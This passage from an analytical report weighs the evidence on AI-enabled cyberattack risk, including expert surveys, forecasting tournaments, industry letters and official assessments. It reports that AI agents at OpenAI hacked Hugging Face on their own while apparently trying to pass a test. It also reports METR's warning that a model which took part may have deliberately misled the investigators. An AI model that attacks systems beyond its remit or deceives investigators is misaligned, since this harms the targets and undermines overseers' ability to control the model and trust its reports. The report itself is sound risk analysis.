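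The Hugging Face attack is the best documented incident, partly because METR could read more than a thousand records of the agents' work. But METR's three investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI decided what they would investigate. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes this limit. The warnings in May and the break-ins at OpenAI on 19 July were outside their remit.

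OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says it disclosed any important omissions. A reader of the LessWrong edition called the terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

METR also had to rely on AI to read most of the records, and the model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. METR caught several mistakes and warned that the model tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events and could have deliberately misled the investigators. The general account is still credible because OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records match on the main events, but the agents' motives and the exact percentages are less certain.

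### Low danger or an early stage?

The small amount of harm could mean that AI-assisted attacks are not very dangerous. Attackers have used AI agents against real organisations for more than a year, and defenders have generally been able to repair the damage. The agents mostly use familiar methods, so familiar defences work against them, and many targets kept them out. When hackers did cause physical damage, as in the French supermarkets, nobody showed that they had needed AI. On this reading, AI adds to existing cybercrime without changing what an attack can destroy.

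The harm may instead have been small because none of these attackers was trying to do much damage. Spies usually want to stay hidden, thieves want something they can sell, and the agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. We can learn little from these incidents about what would happen if someone used the same tools to destroy equipment, or whether a more capable swarm could build the global botnet that Amodei fears.

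These incidents mostly show what criminals could do with older or less capable AI. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations using its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and the Mexican hacker used models that were behind the best available by the end of 2026. If open models with the abilities of GPT-6 Astra arrive in 2027, the record so far will be a poor guide to how criminals use them.

The seven cases in the table are too few to show that AI-assisted attacks rarely cause serious physical harm. If each case had a 5% chance of causing such harm, there would still be a 70% chance that none of them did. Even if the chance were 20% each time, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing no such harm. The record does make it unlikely that most AI-assisted attacks cause physical disasters, though few people have claimed that they do.

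The two readings differ most about attackers who want to cause destruction. If such a group used current AI agents to attack many waterworks and operators kept the water running, that would be much stronger evidence of low danger than another hundred data thefts. If the group cut off the water in even one large city for several weeks, the thefts of 2025 and 2026 would look like early steps toward destructive attacks.

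## What experts and forecasters estimate

Tests and incidents show what AI can do in an attack, but there has been no AI-driven cyber catastrophe from which to calculate a rate. Any probability therefore has to rest on people's judgement. The Delphi study's panel gave a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years. Forecasters who used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, and considered every way AI might kill people, gave figures 60 to 2,100 times lower. Much of that gap comes from the difference in definitions.

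### How the Delphi panel reached 21%

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 people who had worked or published on AI risk, in three rounds from September to November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, and participants rated the severity of only those they said they knew about. Eighty-four people said they knew about weapons and cyberattacks.

Each participant divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description brief, so participants may have imagined quite different policies.

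For weapons and cyberattacks, the average probability of catastrophe was 21.0% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations. When all the participants chose their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included this category, more than chose any other. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%.

The 95% interval around the 21% runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. It describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and does not show how likely such experts are to be right. An average can also hide disagreement. If 70 of the 84 experts had answered 10% and the other 14 had answered 76%, the average would be 21%, although most of the panel would have put the risk at half that. (These answers are invented, but Saeri and colleagues do report that experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes.)

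The answer format may also have raised the figures. People who divide points among boxes tend to put some in every box, and an even split across the five severity levels would give "catastrophic" 20%. The panel did not simply split its points evenly, since its average severity was 3.49 out of 5 and an even split would give 3. But even with mitigations, it gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of being catastrophic, including exposure to toxic content and AI systems that work less well for some groups of people. A 5% chance of global catastrophe from either of these seems high, which suggests that the format or the severity scale pushed small probabilities upwards.

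### Why 21% is not the chance of a cyber catastrophe

The category combines cyberattacks with biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons, so readers can't tell from the published average how much of the risk the experts attributed to cyberattacks. The combined figure would be about 21% if they had put the risk from cyberattacks at 15% and the risk from all the other weapons at 7%, or if they had put cyberattacks at 3% and the other weapons at nearly 19%.

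The category also leaves out part of the cyber risk, because it covers only people who deliberately use AI to attack. An attack that AI agents began by themselves, as at Hugging Face, would fit better under "dangerous capabilities", which received 21.5%. Adding the two figures would not fix this, because the same disaster could count in both categories.

In the study, an event that causes $100 billion of damage counts as a catastrophe even if it kills no one. The other main threshold is a million deaths. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at $13.2 million in 2023 prices. At that value, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,600 deaths, so the damage threshold is about 130 times lower than the death threshold. Governments in poorer countries use lower values, but even at $1 million per death, $100 billion is equivalent to only 100,000 deaths. This imbalance matters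 more for cyberattacks than for threats such as engineered pandemics.

The full scale covers ten kinds of harm, and an outcome counts as catastrophic if any one of them reaches the catastrophic level. For infrastructure, that level is a "continental to global" collapse, such as "multiple countries without power". Spain and Portugal both lost power in April 2025, and most customers had it back by the next morning. That was not a continental collapse on a strict reading, but a participant who relied on the example might have counted a similar blackout caused by hackers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

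A participant could reach $100 billion without a single event of that size by adding up losses over five years, if AI added $20 billion a year to losses from cyberattacks. That would be a small increase in what cybercrime already costs the world each year.

The illustrative loss curves from the earlier discussion of insurance give a rough check on the 21%. They imply a 2% to 15% chance of a cyber event costing at least $100 billion in any five-year period, depending on how quickly frequency falls with size. If AI doubled the frequency of attacks of every size, the range would be 3% to 27%. So 21% would be high but not absurd for a $100 billion cyberattack. The curves don't support a similar figure for an attack that kills a million people.

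### Forecasts with a higher threshold

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute, the 169 participants included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions. They discussed their forecasts in stages and had incentives to be accurate and to persuade others.

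In the tournament, an AI catastrophe meant AI killing more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The median expert gave this a 0.35% chance of happening by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.01%. The often-quoted 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century is the experts' median from the same tournament, where the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

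A newer survey from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, used some of the same definitions and included a question about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both saw a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives roughly 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters by that date.

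| Estimate | Smallest harm that counts | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study: weapons and cyberattacks | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or another catastrophic harm | 2025–2030 | 21% (experts' average) |
| 2026 survey: any AI-driven event | 50 deaths or $100 billion | By 2031 | About 16% (experts), 18% (superforecasters) |
| 2026 survey: AI-related global catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity dead | By 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid (experts) |
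| 2022 tournament: AI catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity dead | By 2030 | 0.35% (experts), 0.01% (superforecasters) |

The two middle rows show how much definitions matter, because the same expert panel answered both questions. Its estimate for the larger disaster was about 16 to 190 times lower than for the smaller one. The Delphi figure is 60 times the tournament experts' figure, which is within that range. Different definitions could therefore explain the whole gap between those two groups of experts, although the comparison is rough because 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million.

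Definitions alone cannot explain why the superforecasters' estimate was as low as 0.01%. Part of the difference may be due to timing, since the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and part is probably real disagreement. But the superforecasters do not dismiss AI risk in general. In 2026 they were more confident than the experts that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050.

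The first two rows are harder to reconcile. The Delphi panel gave one category of risk a 21% probability, higher than the 2026 experts' answers implied for AI-driven events of every kind. The 2026 test also seems easier to meet, since an event had to kill only 50 people to count. The Delphi study included more kinds of harm and didn't require the harm to come from a single event, which may explain some of the gap. It also reports averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the 2026 survey reports medians. Anyone who quotes the 21% should still know about the lower figure.

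The 2026 forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as ways an event of the smaller kind might happen. They considered both more likely than transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Their answers support the claim that cyberattacks are a leading route to a serious accident or attack, but the Forecasting Research Institute did not publish a separate probability for each cause.

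### A forecast about cybercrime alone

The same survey included one question purely about cybercrime. People reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The median expert expected reported losses in 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Experts saw a one-in-four chance of losses reaching at least $93 billion if progress is rapid.

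These forecasts are less alarming than they look, because losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, losses would reach about $87 billion in 2031, well above the median forecast for rapid AI progress. Either the experts expected growth to slow, or they gave too little weight to the recent trend.

Many respondents expected fraud using deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the increase. This is good evidence that specialists think AI will increase the financial losses from cybercrime, but hardly any evidence about attacks on power or water systems. The nine attack scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* are similarly limited, because they concern how much AI increases expected damage, not how likely a catastrophe is.

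### Rankings

Surveys that rank risks reach many more people but collect less detail from each. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* surveyed more than 1,300 specialists and leaders, who rated 33 risks by severity. Cyber insecurity ranked sixth for the next two years. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two lists. Respondents answered in 2025, before Mythos Preview or the attack on Hugging Face, and might rank AI higher on the two-year list today.

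A risk's rank doesn't measure its probability or severity. AI could rise from 30th to fifth because people expect a disaster or because they expect other problems to fade. In a separate World Economic Forum survey about cybersecurity, leaks of sensitive data replaced attackers' growing abilities as the top concern about generative AI. Attackers' abilities had led by 47% to 22% the previous year. Security managers may worry most about the problems they deal with each week.

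Large companies also mention cyber risk more readily than most other AI risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the five risks that made up more than half of all acknowledgements, while almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities. Companies already had to deal with hackers before AI, so adding a sentence about AI-assisted ones takes little effort. About a third of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk.

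### Official assessments

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments, was more cautious. It found that AI helps at many stages of an attack, but that fully autonomous attacks remained limited because AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* explains that agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and could not recover from simple mistakes. The Safety Report still counted cybersecurity among the areas with the strongest evidence of real harm, according to ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats* (2026).

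The judgement about long attacks was out of date within two months, when Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack. The Astra models have since solved a harder range. The second judgement has remained more accurate, since the harm from AI-assisted attacks has grown but still consists mostly of stolen data. A yearly report that describes the evidence carefully can still mislead people who read it six months later.

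The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* in 2026. This expert consultation warns that AI will probably favour attackers at first, by reducing the time and skill they need. With investment and cooperation, the advantage may later move to defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe derived the same pattern from their models, although neither source establishes how long the dangerous period will last.

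### The August letter

In late August 2026, more than 100 companies signed an open letter organised by OpenAI (Coker, 2026, *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*). The letter, which OpenAI published as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. It names hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure as at risk.

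The signatories asked every organisation to work on its defences as urgently as it would respond to a live incident. If a system cannot be repaired without interrupting an essential service, they want its operator to add other protections and check that they work. They asked governments to pay for the defence of services that lack money or staff, and AI companies to provide funding, training and access to their models. They did not commit to specific sums or deadlines themselves, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic & 100+ Tech Firms Warn Of Narrowing Window* reports.

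The letter supports the claim that AI makes cyberattacks worse and implies that some attacks could be very serious, but it gives no probability or estimate of deaths or losses, and it does not claim that civilisation is in danger. The phrase "far more widespread" is also too vague to score as a forecast. If attacks on hospitals doubled, the signatories could say they had been right, while a critic could attribute the increase to normal variation from year to year.

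Many of the letter's signatories would profit if readers followed its advice. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* counted nearly 130 organisations, including security companies such as CrowdStrike and Check Point. The AI companies that signed sell the tools the letter recommends. By September there were more than 150 signatories, and TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* lists major banks and Hugging Face among them. Banks mostly buy security, so they have less reason to exaggerate the need for it. The Israeli news site ynet reported that Meta and Elon Musk's xAI had not signed. However, a company can stay out of a rival's campaign for many reasons.

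Commercial interest gives more reason to doubt the letter's recommendation of more AI for defenders than its warning that AI will help attackers. The National Academies and the British and American cyber agencies also expect AI to help attackers, and they have no AI models to sell. Giving defenders more AI may be good advice, but so is disconnecting water pumps from the internet, from which AI companies would earn nothing.

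### Hassabis's "early warning shots"

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said at an AI summit in Dublin in October that the year's hacking incidents were not major because AI systems "aren't that powerful yet" (The Indian Express, *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*). He thought such incidents could become major within the next year or two if companies and governments did not do more to secure the systems.

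Hassabis attributes the small amount of harm to the weakness of current AI, but another reason is that the attackers mostly wanted information. More capable AI would make a destructive attack easier, but a person or an AI would still have to attempt one. His forecast is also conditional, so if 2027 passes without serious harm, he may have been wrong or people may have heeded his warning. Amodei's forecast that a swarm will control the internet within 6–12 months is bolder and therefore easier to check.

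Hassabis wants an international body to certify AI systems and update its requirements as the risks change. He also wants defenders to use new models before general release, according to Cybernews' *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*. That would lengthen the head start that many slow-moving operators depend on.

Some forecasters in the 2026 survey doubted that AI would ever kill 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters, or "warning shots", to lead to protective laws first. Others expected rapid progress to leave too little time for such laws.

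### Who answers, and who pays

People who study AI risk for a living are more likely than others to think it is serious, and those who worry most may be the most willing to answer a survey about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 20% completed the survey. Suppose respondents put a risk at 21% on average and non-respondents would have put it at 5%. The average for everyone invited would then be about 8%. Nobody knows what the non-respondents would have said, but at that response rate, this uncertainty matters more than the statistical interval.

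Financial conflicts of interest are a smaller concern in the Delphi study than in the August letter. Only nine of the study's 272 participants worked for leading AI companies. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the research and reviewed its design, and that two bank employees sat on the panel. Two people could hardly have changed the overall result, and the researchers say the bank did not influence the analysis.

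The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) quotes Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, as saying that risks this high "would be treated as intolerable" in nuclear power and aviation. The comparison is less alarming because the numbers mean different things. Aviation regulators can draw on millions of flights and the failure rates of individual parts, whereas Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of expert belief. The figures are still a reasonable basis for precautions, because regulators cannot wait for a record of catastrophes before acting.

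### Forecasters without a record

Forecasters learn from seeing their predictions succeed or fail, and catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose one expert gives a cyber catastrophe a 21% chance in five years and another gives it 2%. Five years without one would favour the second expert by only 0.98 to 0.79, or about 1.24 to 1. It would take about 14 such periods, or 70 years, for the evidence to favour the second expert by 20 to 1, and AI will have changed a great deal long before then.

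Smaller events provide a little evidence. On the forecasting site Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters gave this a 1% chance, and it did not happen.

A later question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), had a much lower threshold. It covered critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before July 2026, and a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could qualify. The final forecast from 67 people was 4%, and again nothing qualified.

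Both crowds were right, but even if each event had had a 20% chance of happening, there would have been a 64% chance that neither did. The RAND question also required credible reports that a state was responsible and that AI had played a substantial part. Such questions partly measure what investigators can prove. The French refrigerator attack in October would have failed the AI condition even if it had happened in time.

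Forecasters have been too cautious about AI's abilities, for which there is a better record of forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced in July 2025 that their systems had reached that standard. This is a stronger reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates of AI's future abilities than their estimates of deaths, because deaths also depend on whether anyone attempts a destructive attack and how quickly engineers can restore the water supply.
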